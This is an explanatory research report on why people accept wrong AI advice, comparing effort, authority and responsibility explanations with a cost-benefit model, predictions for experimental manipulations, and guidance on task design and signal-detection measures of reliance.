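# Does effort explain overreliance on AI? Experiments with cheaper checking and forced judgement

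## Overreliance and the claim that effort causes it

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's answer when that answer is wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists study it in experiments where a person makes a decision with an AI's advice on the screen and the experimenter knows which advice is wrong. One common explanation is that checking advice takes mental effort, which people would rather avoid. Experimenters have tested this explanation mainly by making the advice easier to check, or by making people form their own judgement before they accept it. But overreliance could have other causes. By the mid-1990s, researchers on cockpit automation had named two: people may defer to the machine as an authority, or they may feel that it shares responsibility for the outcome.

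### A wrong message and a correct gauge

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a simulated flight that has all the parts of such an experiment. A student sits at a monitor divided into quadrants. One quadrant shows a drifting target circle, which the student must track continuously with a joystick. Another shows four gauges, and when one enters its red zone, the student must press its button. In a third, an automated monitoring aid posts messages about these events and recommends a response. The experimenter has told the student that the gauges are always accurate and that the aid is not. The aid then posts a message that a gauge is in the red and recommends pressing its button, while the gauge, a few centimetres away, shows a normal reading.

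Checking this message takes only a glance, but even that has a drawback, because the target keeps moving while the student looks away from it. The aid was a simple monitor, unlike a language model, but someone who asks a chatbot for the date of a treaty with a history book open on the desk is in much the same position.

If the student presses the button, the student has overrelied once. Experimenters measure overreliance as the share of wrong-advice trials on which the person follows the advice. A student who obeys three wrong messages out of six has a rate of 50 percent, regardless of what the student did when the advice was right. Underreliance means rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, and its rate is calculated only from right-advice trials. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines appropriate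 reliance as accepting a correct answer or correcting an incorrect one.

Experiments need to report overreliance and underreliance together. A student who obeys every message has 100 percent overreliance and no underreliance, while one who tosses a coin each time has about 50 percent of both. The second student overrelies less but is no better at telling good messages from bad. This ability is called discrimination, and it differs from a general readiness to accept advice. An experiment that reports only overreliance cannot show whether discrimination improved. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what a person does case by case. A questionnaire about trust cannot replace the missing measure, because people can distrust a system and still have to use it.

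Studies still define overreliance differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) measured it as the probability that a person errs given that the aid has erred. Participants had only two possible answers, soldier present or soldier absent, so erring on such a trial meant agreeing with the aid. Where a task offers ten answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong, which is a mistake but not overreliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) use a stricter definition that counts only people who switched from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one. It leaves out people who had already reached the same wrong answer themselves, because their agreement doesn't show whether the advice influenced them. However, this definition requires experimenters to collect an answer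 before showing the advice, and answering first is itself one of the treatments researchers use to reduce overreliance.

### Habit or choice

According to the effort account, people overrely on AI because checking takes mental work or time they would rather not give. The account has two forms. The first, in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), is based on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind that uses rules of thumb (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). System 1 handles most daily decisions, usually well enough, and includes the practised pattern-matching of experts. System 2 takes more effort, so people use it rarely, and only when something triggers it.

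According to this argument, people over-rely on AI advice because they are averse to the effort of working through each recommendation and any explanation that comes with it. Instead, they form a general impression of how competent the AI is and apply that impression to each new case. When the AI is wrong, the impression still favours acceptance, and nothing in the routine prompts a closer look. An explanation may not help, because people can take its mere presence as a sign of competence without examining its content. Psychologists call a person who thinks this way a cognitive miser, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the idea to people who write with generative AI.

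Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, not an inevitable product of human cognition. In their cost-benefit framework, which they take from behavioural economics, a person can engage with the task, by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer, or can simply rely on the AI. Engaging takes effort and time but brings benefits such as money or professional accomplishment. The person forms a sense of each strategy's value, or subjective utility, and chooses the one that seems most valuable. In one of their examples, few people send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would have serious consequences. Overreliance should also be rarer where the right answer is easy to get, such as when judging whether a tweet is positive in tone.

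On this view, overreliance can even be reasonable. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) contains a formal model in which people who know they are more accurate than the AI still do best to accept its answer, because the gain from overriding it isn't worth the effort.

Both forms start from the premise that thinking takes effort people would rather avoid. In the dual-process form, this explains why people have a habit of accepting advice. They follow the habit on any given trial without weighing the effort, so the remedy is to interrupt it. In the cost-benefit form, people weigh the effort when they decide, so their behaviour should change when the effort of checking or the value of a right answer changes. Suppose Skitka's experimenter had offered the student a large bonus for every correct response. If the student is weighing effort against reward, the bonus should make them look at the gauges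 more often, even without an interruption. If the student is pressing buttons out of habit, locking the button for two seconds might do more than the money.

It would be hard to separate the two forms perfectly in an experiment. Moving the gauge right next to the message makes checking easier, but it may also catch the student's eye and so break the habit. Asking participants whether they weighed the effort of checking against its benefits would not settle the question either, since Vasconcelos and colleagues suppose that people do this subconsciously. A habit may also develop from earlier choices. A student who has found over fifty trials that checking is rarely worth the effort may stop considering it, and then take a while to notice that the effort required has changed.

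People also differ in how much they mind mental work. Need for cognition, measured by questionnaire, is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and Buçinca and colleagues treat it as a stable personality trait. If mental work deters people from checking, those who enjoy it should be less deterred. Both forms of the effort account can accommodate this, either because these people find thinking less unpleasant or because they switch into System 2 more readily. But experimenters cannot assign need for cognition to participants the way they can assign a bonus, and people who score high on it may differ in other ways, such as skill at the task.

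### Authority and responsibility

These ideas are older than current AI. In the 1990s, researchers worried about automation in the cockpit, where computers had begun to calculate routes and diagnose faults. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and underuse of it "disuse", the forerunners of overreliance and underreliance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, describe automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid failed to flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong directive. Overreliance as defined above corresponds to errors of commission.

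Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both following an aid without verifying its directive and following it despite contrary information from another source. The effort of checking is a natural explanation for the first but a much weaker one for the second, where the person has already checked.

In 1996, Mosier and Skitka proposed three explanations for overreliance, as Dzindolet and colleagues recount. Today's effort account developed from one of them, the cognitive miser hypothesis, and the other two are alternatives to it.

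The authority account is the claim that people overrely because they give the AI's advice more weight than the evidence warrants, even when they have that evidence. Dzindolet and colleagues say people trust an automated system because they believe it is more reliable than it is, or more reliable than they are. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press article on Skitka's work, describes something closer to obedience, in which people follow the computer as an authority figure even against contradictory information. A person who wrongly believes that an AI is almost never mistaken may be drawing a sensible conclusion from a false premise, and accurate information about its record might be enough to change the behaviour. Deference to the machine as such would be harder to change. The instructions in the gauge trial leave little room for the false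 premise, so a student who reads the gauge, remembers that gauges are always right and presses the button anyway has given the message too much weight. Following an AI whose record really is better than one's own is not deference in this sense, even when it turns out badly.

According to the responsibility account, people overrely on AI because they feel it is partly responsible for the outcome. The idea comes from research on groups. People clap and cheer less loudly in a crowd than alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing, and researchers thought a computer could have the same effect as other group members. Skitka asked her participants how far they agreed that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns of a related problem in military systems, which it calls a "moral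 buffer". It treats the problem as worse when users see an interface as a legitimate authority, so perceived authority and a reduced sense of responsibility can act together.

Dzindolet and colleagues placed the burdens of working hard (fatigue, boredom, the number of other tasks) under diffused responsibility. They drew on a theory that people in groups exert themselves when they think their effort is needed, success will be rewarded and the reward is worth the work. Their responsibility hypothesis therefore included much of what is now the cost-benefit framework. Keeping the two separate is clearer. The effort account covers verification cost, which is the time and mental work needed to find out whether an answer is right, while the responsibility account concerns who is accountable for the result.

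Researchers had usually studied complacency, a lack of suspicion in people who monitor a machine, separately from automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the older research, analysed the cognitive processes involved in both, and offered a single model centred on attention. They linked complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The student can check a gauge without thinking hard, but has to neglect the moving target to do it, so an experimenter who counts only the difficulty of the check will underestimate how much it demands of the student.

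A student who never looks at the gauge may be saving effort, treating the message as good enough evidence, or assuming that checking the gauges is the aid's job. The failure to check looks the same in each case, so an experimenter can't identify the cause just by observing it and has to change something about the task.

### Two ways of putting effort to the test

One approach is to make checking easier while keeping the problems and the AI's mistakes the same. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this with mazes, varying how hard an AI's explanation was to use. If people overrely on AI because checking takes effort, they should do so less when checking is easier. The AI's authority and the person's accountability stay the same, so they could not easily explain a drop in overreliance.

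That inference holds only if the manipulation changes the effort of checking and little else. Adding an explanation may make the AI easier to check, which would reduce overreliance, but it may also make the AI look more competent, which would increase it. Comparing an easy explanation with a hard one is a cleaner test. People must also have something to check in both conditions. Dzindolet and colleagues showed each picture of terrain for about three quarters of a second and asked for the decision on a later screen, when no amount of effort could have verified the aid's verdict. Leaving the picture up would have changed more than the effort of checking, because it would have made checking possible and given people better evidence.

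The other approach leaves the AI's answer as it is and changes the procedure so that people have to think. Buçinca and colleagues took the idea from medicine, where a cognitive forcing function is anything that disrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a diagnostic time-out or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Their meal-planning experiment used three versions, in which participants had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. In dual-process terms, such a procedure triggers analysis that people would otherwise skip out of habit. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead see it as changing how much effort people save by relying on the AI. Once people have worked out their own answer, accepting the AI's no longer saves them that work. Answering first therefore looks like a strong test of the effort explanation, because someone who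 reaches the right answer and then gives it up for the AI's wrong one cannot be doing so to avoid solving the problem.

Participants may still be able to save effort by accepting the advice, however. If it conflicts with their own answer, they can give in rather than work out which is right. They may also type a careless guess just to get to the advice, since the procedure can't make them think. If overreliance falls, something other than effort could explain it. People who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it because it is theirs, or feel more responsible for the result, and the advice can no longer influence how they first look at the problem.

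## What each explanation predicts when the cost of checking changes

An experiment can separate effort from authority and responsibility only where the three explanations predict different results. Vasconcelos and colleagues described their cost-benefit framework in words, which makes it hard to see where the predictions differ. The small model below, which is original to this report, puts the framework into symbols and adds terms for trust in the AI and for felt responsibility. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledged that trust affects reliance but tried to neutralise it in their experiments.

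### When checking is worth the trouble

A person has an AI's answer on the screen and can accept it as it stands or check it first. The model needs five quantities:

- p is the chance, as the person sees it, that the AI is right.
- q is the chance, as the person sees it, of ending up right after a check.
- B is the value of a right answer, such as a bonus.
- r is the share of that value that the person feels is theirs, from 0 to 1.
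- C is the cost of checking, in the same units as B.

Accepting the answer unchecked brings an expected p × r × B. Checking brings q × r × B but costs C. The person therefore checks when

(q − p) × r × B > C

With p = 0.80, q = 0.95 and r = 1, a check raises the chance of being right by 15 percentage points. That is worth 7.5 cents when the bonus is 50 cents and 0.15 cents when it is 1 cent, the two bonuses Vasconcelos and colleagues paid in one of their experiments. Someone who would give up 3 cents to avoid checking should check for the larger bonus and accept the AI's answer unchecked for the smaller one.

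At the smaller bonus this person follows every wrong answer, so their overreliance is 100 percent, even though they judge the AI accurately and choose sensibly. A high overreliance rate therefore does not prove poor judgement. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, reaches a similar conclusion with simulated agents who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. Even agents with accurate beliefs who always take the best option accept some wrong answers.

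*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) contains the closest published counterpart to the inequality. In it, a worker hands a task to an AI and chooses how hard to verify the result by weighing the gain from verifying against its cost. The gain is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of catching the error, times what the worker gains by redoing the task. In the simpler model here, C covers both the verifying and any redoing, and solving the whole problem oneself counts as a check with a high C.

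Huang and colleagues show that behaviour in such a model changes abruptly, so two workers who differ slightly in their ability to catch errors may work in quite different ways. Behaviour also changes abruptly with cost. If a check is worth 7.5 cents, a worker will skip it at 20 cents and still skip it at 10, but will do it at 5. An experiment that makes checking somewhat easier and finds no effect therefore doesn't refute the effort account, because the check may still have cost more than it was worth. A group's average should change more smoothly, because real people have different costs and Biswas's agents choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not always.

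In some tasks a check adds nothing, so q equals p and making the check easier cannot matter. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) places tasks and explanations on a spectrum that has, at one end, problems whose outcomes are unrelated to the information on the screen. Before making a check easier, an experimenter should therefore establish that people who check become more accurate.

### Two forms of authority

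In the first form of the authority explanation, people overestimate p, the chance that the AI is right. If a check gives the right verdict 95 times in 100, however accurate the AI is, and the bonus is 50 cents, then the check is worth 2.5 cents to a person who thinks the AI is right 90 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 cents at 80 percent. At 95 percent, the check is worth nothing to them, so they leave the answer unchecked and look the same as someone who finds checking too much work. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people check AI output, includes both influences. In the model, people examine the output when they doubt it or trust their own judgement more, and they avoid mental effort when they can.

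People can stop looking for information too soon even when their beliefs are accurate. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a decision maker who reads an AI's advice and then decides how much more information to buy. In one example, a patient may be in any of three conditions, one of which makes treatment harmful. The advice can seem decisive enough that the decision maker skips a diagnostic test they would otherwise have ordered. Their decisions then get worse on average, even though they interpret the advice correctly and weigh the costs optimally.

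Chen and colleagues also prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states of the world. So if an experiment finds that people do worse on average with an AI than without one in a two-answer task, optimal effort-saving cannot be the whole reason, at least if they know how reliable the AI is and their costs have the general form the proof assumes.

In the second form of authority, people check, find evidence against the AI and follow it anyway. They discount the evidence. To include this, let c be the share of wrong-advice trials on which people check, m the share of those checks that miss the error, and f the share of detected errors on which people still follow the advice. Then

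overreliance = (1 − c) + c × [m + (1 − m) × f]

If people check 60 percent of the time and miss 5 percent of the errors they look for, overreliance is 43 percent when nobody follows an error they have detected (f = 0) and 54 percent when people follow one detected error in five (f = 0.2). If everyone checks, overreliance falls to 5 percent when f = 0 but only to 24 percent when f = 0.2. Easier checks and larger bonuses mainly raise the checking rate, c, and give people who have already found an error no new reason to reject it.

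Many experiments cannot separate c from f because they record only whether people accepted the wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. It lists one study, in which people solved mazes with simulated AI advice, as measuring only reliance. Experimenters can estimate both c and f if they also record whether participants opened the source or traced the path.

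People who follow an AI's advice against contrary evidence aren't always discounting that evidence. Suppose the check is right 95 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent of the time, in a task with two possible answers and independent errors. The AI is right and the check wrong in 4 percent of cases (0.80 × 0.05), and the reverse happens in 19 percent (0.20 × 0.95). The AI is therefore right in only about 17 percent of conflicts, so people should reject its advice when the two disagree. But someone who believes that the AI is right 96 percent of the time will calculate that it is right in 56 percent of conflicts, and will follow it because their p is too high, even though they haven't discounted the check.

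We can clearly tell the two forms apart only when the contrary evidence is conclusive. Skitka told her students that the gauges were never wrong, so no value of p below 1 could justify obeying the message over the gauge. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed AI advice against clear evidence, which left them and others worse off. Whether that counts as discounting depends on how clear the evidence was to them.

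### Responsibility as a smaller stake

Felt responsibility (r) and the stakes (B) enter the model only as a product, so low felt responsibility has the same effect as low stakes. A person who feels that a tenth of a 50-cent bonus depends on them (r = 0.1) values the check at 0.75 cents, the same as someone who feels fully responsible for a 5-cent bonus.

Huang and colleagues describe a similar gap between a worker and their institution. In their numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. If B is the institution's stake, the worker's r is about 0.54. So even a worker with no bias or mistaken belief may verify less than the institution would like.

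A bonus can therefore make up for missing responsibility. People who check more when the pay is higher may have felt fully responsible all along, or may have felt hardly responsible until the sum grew large enough. To isolate r, an experimenter has to change who answers for the outcome but keep the stakes the same. That is difficult because having to answer for a decision usually brings new stakes, such as the embarrassment of defending a mistake.

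### Predictions for five manipulations

The table shows what each account predicts for overreliance. The effort column assumes an accurate p and full responsibility, and the responsibility column lowers r. The authority column gives separate predictions for the two forms of that account where they differ. "Shared" marks a prediction that at least two accounts make, so the result cannot distinguish between them.

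| Change in the experiment | Effort account | Authority account | Responsibility account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking costs less (lower C) | Falls (shared) | High p: falls less, or not at all. Discounting: people check more but still follow some errors they find | Falls (shared) |
| A right answer pays more (higher B) | Falls (shared) | High p: falls less, or not at all. Discounting: people check more but still follow some errors they find | Falls (shared) |
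| Checking costs almost nothing (C near zero) | Falls to the share of errors that checks miss (shared) | High p: falls just as far if the check is conclusive (shared). Discounting: stays higher | Falls just as far unless r is zero (shared) |
| People judge before they see the advice | Falls, as people keep right answers they have worked out (shared) | Persists, as people give up right answers for the AI's | Falls, for the same reason (shared) |
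| People learn that the outcome is theirs alone, with the stakes unchanged (higher r) | No change (shared) | No change (shared) | Falls |

If overreliance falls when checking becomes cheaper, effort plays a part, since a lower C can work only through the decision to check. But the fall doesn't show why people valued checking so little, because an inflated p or a low r would also have made a moderate cost too high. The size of the fall would be informative if experimenters knew C in cents, but they seldom do.

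These predictions concern the effort of checking the AI's advice, not the effort of reading it. In an extension of their model, Chen and colleagues find that making AI advice easier to interpret can make decisions worse. An interface that makes the AI's answer easier to understand may therefore have the opposite effect from one that makes its errors easier to find.

When people judge first, the effort of solving the problem appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, leaving only the smaller effort of working out why two answers differ. This prediction depends on participants making a real attempt at the problem, an assumption that *Verification Learning Theory* states explicitly and calls compliance.

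The last row assumes that accountability raises only the sense of ownership. If it also raises the stakes, the effort account predicts a fall in overreliance too. An experimenter can then vary both accountability and the effort checking takes, since the model implies that accountability should stop mattering when checking takes almost no effort.

Two results would count most strongly against effort as the whole explanation. The first is overreliance that remains when checking takes no effort. Everyone should then check, so c is 1, and if the error is impossible to miss, m is 0. Any remaining overreliance equals f, the share of known errors that people follow. In practice, few checks take no effort, and even glancing at Skitka's gauges takes some. Asking participants afterwards what the gauge read would show whether they had the evidence.

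The other result is that people work out the right answer and then abandon it for the AI's wrong one, even though they have already done the work of solving the problem. But switching may still be reasonable. If a person is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, again with two possible answers and independent errors, the AI is right in 63 percent of their disagreements. The person does best to switch every time they disagree, even though this sometimes means giving up a right answer. If the person is right 90 percent of the time, the AI is right in only 31 percent of disagreements, and switching is a mistake. The result therefore supports the authority explanation only where people are at least as accurate as the AI and have reason to know it.

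Neither result rules out every version of the responsibility account. People may follow advice they know to be wrong if they expect more blame for overruling the AI than for following it, and the model leaves out this difference in expected blame.

### Is mental effort a cost?

All of this assumes that people try to save mental effort. Psychologists describe an effort-accuracy trade-off, in which people choose between ways of deciding that differ in how much work they take and how often they succeed. For example, *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* reports that participants choosing a film put in little effort when all the options were attractive. They worked harder when most were unappealing and finding the good one mattered more.

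The most direct evidence comes from *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013), which put a price on the work. It used the N-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the person reports whether each matches the letter N places earlier. After practising every level, 25 younger and 25 older adults chose repeatedly between a harder level for $2 and the easiest level for less. The computer raised the smaller offer after each refusal and lowered it after each acceptance, until the two options were about equally attractive. Younger adults gave up $1.02 on average to do the 1-back instead of the 4-back, and older adults gave up $1.60.

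This procedure, called cognitive effort discounting, rules out some simpler explanations. Westbrook and colleagues paid participants for keeping up their effort, not for their scores, so participants had no financial reason to fear mistakes. They still discounted harder levels more after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and response time. People who gave up more money to avoid the work scored lower on a need for cognition questionnaire, but the relationship explained only about 10 percent of the variation, so the questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring C.

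Other researchers let people choose freely between an easier and a harder task. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 participants chose the easier one 65 percent of the time. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* found that people were fairly indifferent when the two tasks were close in difficulty, and that some preferred the harder one. In overreliance experiments, people may therefore not notice that a slightly easier check is easier.

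It is less clear what the cost consists of. According to *What matters in making demand-based decisions*, researchers have variously equated effort with time, with demands on the mental processes that control attention and action, and with avoiding errors. *Wagers for work* adds that nobody knows which parts of working memory and control cost most. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* notes that research has not settled how cost grows with effort. One popular theory treats the feeling of effort as a signal of opportunity cost, meaning what the person could be doing with the same mental resources. That theory fits Skitka's experiment with students and a moving target well, but *When do we experience effort?* rejects cost-based theories of the feeling. Experimenters don't have to settle that dispute, since people may avoid demanding work whatever the feeling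 turns out to be. But they can't calculate C from the size of a maze or the length of an explanation, and at best can say which of two checks costs more.

### Whether the effort account can fail

Because C can't be observed directly, the effort account could fit any result. If participants still accept wrong answers at a 50-cent bonus, its defenders can say the check must have cost them more than 7.5 cents, and if participants stop, that it must have cost less. This reasoning is circular, because the cost is inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Uncertainty about p, q and r makes the account even easier to fit to the results.

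The economists Caplin and Dean (2015) studied the same problem in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. They worked out which patterns of mistakes could come from someone who weighs the cost of information against its benefits. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) explains the two parts of their test. First, given what people have learned, they must not be able to do better by systematically replacing one action with another. Second, they must not be able to gain in total by exchanging what they learn in one decision problem for what they learn in another.

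To apply the second condition to bonuses, suppose people were right 90 percent of the time for 1 cent and 80 percent of the time for 50 cents. They would earn an average of 40.9 cents from one trial of each kind. If they swapped their levels of care between the two bonuses, they would earn 45.8 cents for the same total effort. Provided that the cost of checking does not depend on the bonus, no cost could make the original pattern sensible. So the effort account can fail this test, but only if people are less accurate when the bonus is higher. People who accept everything at both bonuses are consistent with the account, because a high enough C would explain their behaviour.

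Knowing the cost would not be enough either without knowing the payoffs. Lipnowski and Ravid (2022), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove that for a known cost of learning, almost any behaviour when choosing from a single set of options is optimal under some payoffs. Comparing choices across different sets of options makes a test possible. The problem applies to overreliance experiments because the bonus is rarely the whole payoff. Some participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments enjoyed solving mazes, which gave them a reason to engage regardless of pay.

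One remedy is to estimate the effort cost of checking in one condition and use it to predict behaviour in another. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, asked whether an effort cost inferred from people's movements in one physical setting could explain their movements in others, since otherwise it might be only a fit to the data. For AI advice, an experimenter could find the bonus at which half the participants begin to check, then predict how many will check at a different bonus.

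Another remedy is to measure effort avoidance separately. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, participants chose between the task whose effort was in question and an easier one, and took the easier one on 87 percent of trials. Vasconcelos and colleagues adapted effort discounting to mazes. They had 76 new participants choose between 100 credits for working with the AI's suggestion alone and fewer credits for working with an explanation too. Participants gave up about 19 more credits (just under 2 cents at the exchange rate for those mazes) for an explanation that highlighted the path than for one that described it in words.

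This price supports the framework, but it reflects more than effort. Participants earned credits only for right answers, so a clearer explanation also improved their chance of being paid. Westbrook and colleagues had avoided this problem by paying for effort alone. The prices and overreliance rates also came from different people, so the results show that the two vary together across conditions, but not that the people who most dislike checking are the ones who overrely.

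A stricter experiment would measure, in money, how costly each participant finds checking when their pay does not depend on accuracy, and would ask how reliable they think the AI is. Suppose someone prices the check at 2 cents, puts p at 0.80 and q at 0.95, and still accepts the AI's answer unchecked when a 50-cent bonus is at stake. The effort account fits this person only if they feel that less than about 27 percent of the bonus is theirs to win or lose, and in that case low responsibility explains much of their decision not to check.

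## Choosing a task and measuring reliance

All these predictions concern overreliance rates, which depend on the task as well as the person. A badly chosen task can hide the effect of easier checking or produce an effect unrelated to effort.

### The task and the AI's mistakes

The task should offer several possible answers, because a person who ignores the advice and guesses will sometimes match wrong advice, which counts as overreliance. Guessing produces 50 percent overreliance with two answers and 25 percent with four, which is why Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes with four exits. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, which lowers the rate to about 10 percent.

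These figures assume that all the wrong answers are equally tempting. In the meal-planning task, the AI's wrong suggestion was always the ingredient with the second most carbohydrate, and people working alone may have picked it more than one time in ten. Experimenters can measure this rate by giving some participants the same questions without advice and counting how often they choose the AI's wrong answer. Only agreement above that rate shows that the advice influenced participants.

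The task must also be hard enough that checking takes some effort, since a check that takes a second can't become much easier. But people must be able to solve it, or they will learn nothing from checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their mazes on six crowd workers. They kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard one only if at least one failed. They also wanted a task that needed no specialist knowledge. Expertise makes checking easier for some participants than for others, so the same change to the interface may affect them very differently.

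The AI should be about as accurate as the participants are on their own. If it is much better, accepting every answer is sensible, and high overreliance is weak evidence about effort. In the meal-planning task, the AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time, while people without an AI did so only 42 percent of the time. The gap was similar in an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87 percent of the time and people 51 percent. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed that experiment and judged it poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together, because the AI consistently outperformed the people.

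Vasconcelos and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 80 percent after people in pilot studies scored 83.5 percent. But the pilot score is an average across all difficulty levels. People were probably more accurate than the AI on the easy mazes and may have been less accurate on the hard ones. If so, accepting the AI's answer would have made more sense on the hard mazes. An experimenter who varies difficulty should match the AI's accuracy to people's at each level.

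Participants also need a chance to learn how accurate the AI is. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave theirs practice questions with feedback, including some that the AI got wrong, then withheld feedback during the main task so that opinions of the AI would not change. Asking participants to estimate the AI's accuracy would show whether they had learned it.

Finally, each participant needs to see enough wrong answers from the AI. Buçinca and colleagues showed each person three per condition, so an individual's overreliance could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. Someone who follows wrong advice half the time would score either 0 or 100 percent one time in four by chance. With six wrong answers, the number Vasconcelos and colleagues used for their easier mazes, that would happen about 3 percent of the time. Averages over a large group vary much less, so three per person may be enough to compare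 two conditions, but not to identify which people overrely or to relate their rates to a trait such as need for cognition.

Adding wrong answers creates other problems. At 80 percent accuracy, 20 wrong answers require 100 trials, and checking may feel like more effort as participants tire. A less accurate AI would produce 20 wrong answers in fewer trials, but people would have good reason to distrust it. Participants may also notice which kinds of question the AI gets wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues guarded against this by spreading the errors over mazes with short, medium and long solutions.

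### Whether checking became cheaper

An experimenter who tries to make checking easier needs separate evidence that it became easier. Without it, unchanged overreliance could mean either that effort doesn't matter or that the new check took as much work as the old one.

Ratings are the simplest evidence, but their wording matters. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with the statement "I found this task difficult." The average was 2.84 with cognitive forcing functions and 2.86 with ordinary explanations, even though the forcing functions reduced overreliance when participants chose which ingredient to remove. People working without an AI averaged 3.66, so the question could detect a large difference. But it asked about the whole task, and participants may have been thinking more about the meals than the advice. Asking how much work it took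 to find out whether the AI was right would measure the effort of checking more directly.

Time per trial is hard to interpret because it depends on both how often people check and how long each check takes. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and people check on 40 percent of trials, which adds an average of 8 seconds per trial. If a new display cuts the check to 10 seconds and people then check on 80 percent of trials, checking still adds an average of 8 seconds.

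A better method is to have a separate group check every answer, and to record how long they take and how often they reach the right verdict. Because checking is required, their times reflect only the effort of checking. Their accuracy shows whether the new display also made checks more reliable. If it did, the experimenter has changed the benefit of checking as well as the effort it takes.

### Discrimination and scepticism

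Suppose participants see 100 answers from an AI, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. At baseline they follow 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. The experimenter then tests two new interfaces, treatments B and C. Participants follow 68 right answers and 6 wrong ones with treatment B, and 58 right answers and 6 wrong ones with treatment C. Overreliance falls from 70 percent to 30 percent in both cases, so the treatments look equally successful by that measure alone.

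Signal detection theory can tell them apart. Researchers developed it to describe how well an observer picks out a signal from noise, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to advice. In this model, each of the AI's answers seems more or less believable to the person. Right answers seem more believable than wrong ones on average, but the two sets overlap, like neighbouring bell curves. The person follows any answer that seems believable enough to pass a certain threshold.

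Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the person cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. Response bias, written c, is the position of the bar. A negative c means that the person tends to accept advice, a positive c means that they tend to reject it, and at 0 the bar stands halfway between the two centres. The formulas are

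d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of right advice that a person follows. The false alarm rate, or overreliance, is the share of wrong advice that they follow. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.95) is 1.64. At baseline, people follow 95 percent of right advice and 70 percent of wrong advice, so d′ is 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12.

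| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76 | 14 | 70% | 5% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Treatment B | 68 | 6 | 30% | 15% | 1.56 | −0.26 |
| Treatment C | 58 | 6 | 30% | 27.5% | 1.12 | −0.04 |

Treatment B makes people better at telling right advice from wrong, while treatment C only makes them more sceptical. Under C, their d′ is unchanged, and they reject 18 more right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. A warning that the AI is unreliable could have the same effect without making any answers easier to check.

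Overall accuracy can mislead too. If following right advice and rejecting wrong advice both count as good decisions, people make 82 good decisions at baseline, 82 with treatment B and 72 with treatment C. Treatment B appears to have no effect because the 8 right answers people lose cancel out the 8 wrong ones they avoid. When 80 percent of the advice is right, it is hard to score higher than by accepting nearly all of it.

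The best position for the bar therefore depends on how often the advice is right in the cases counted. Berger and colleagues count only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the AI is right in about half of these cases, and a c of 0 is best. Accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can hurt when it is less accurate. Values of d′ and c from disagreements alone can't be compared with values from all trials.

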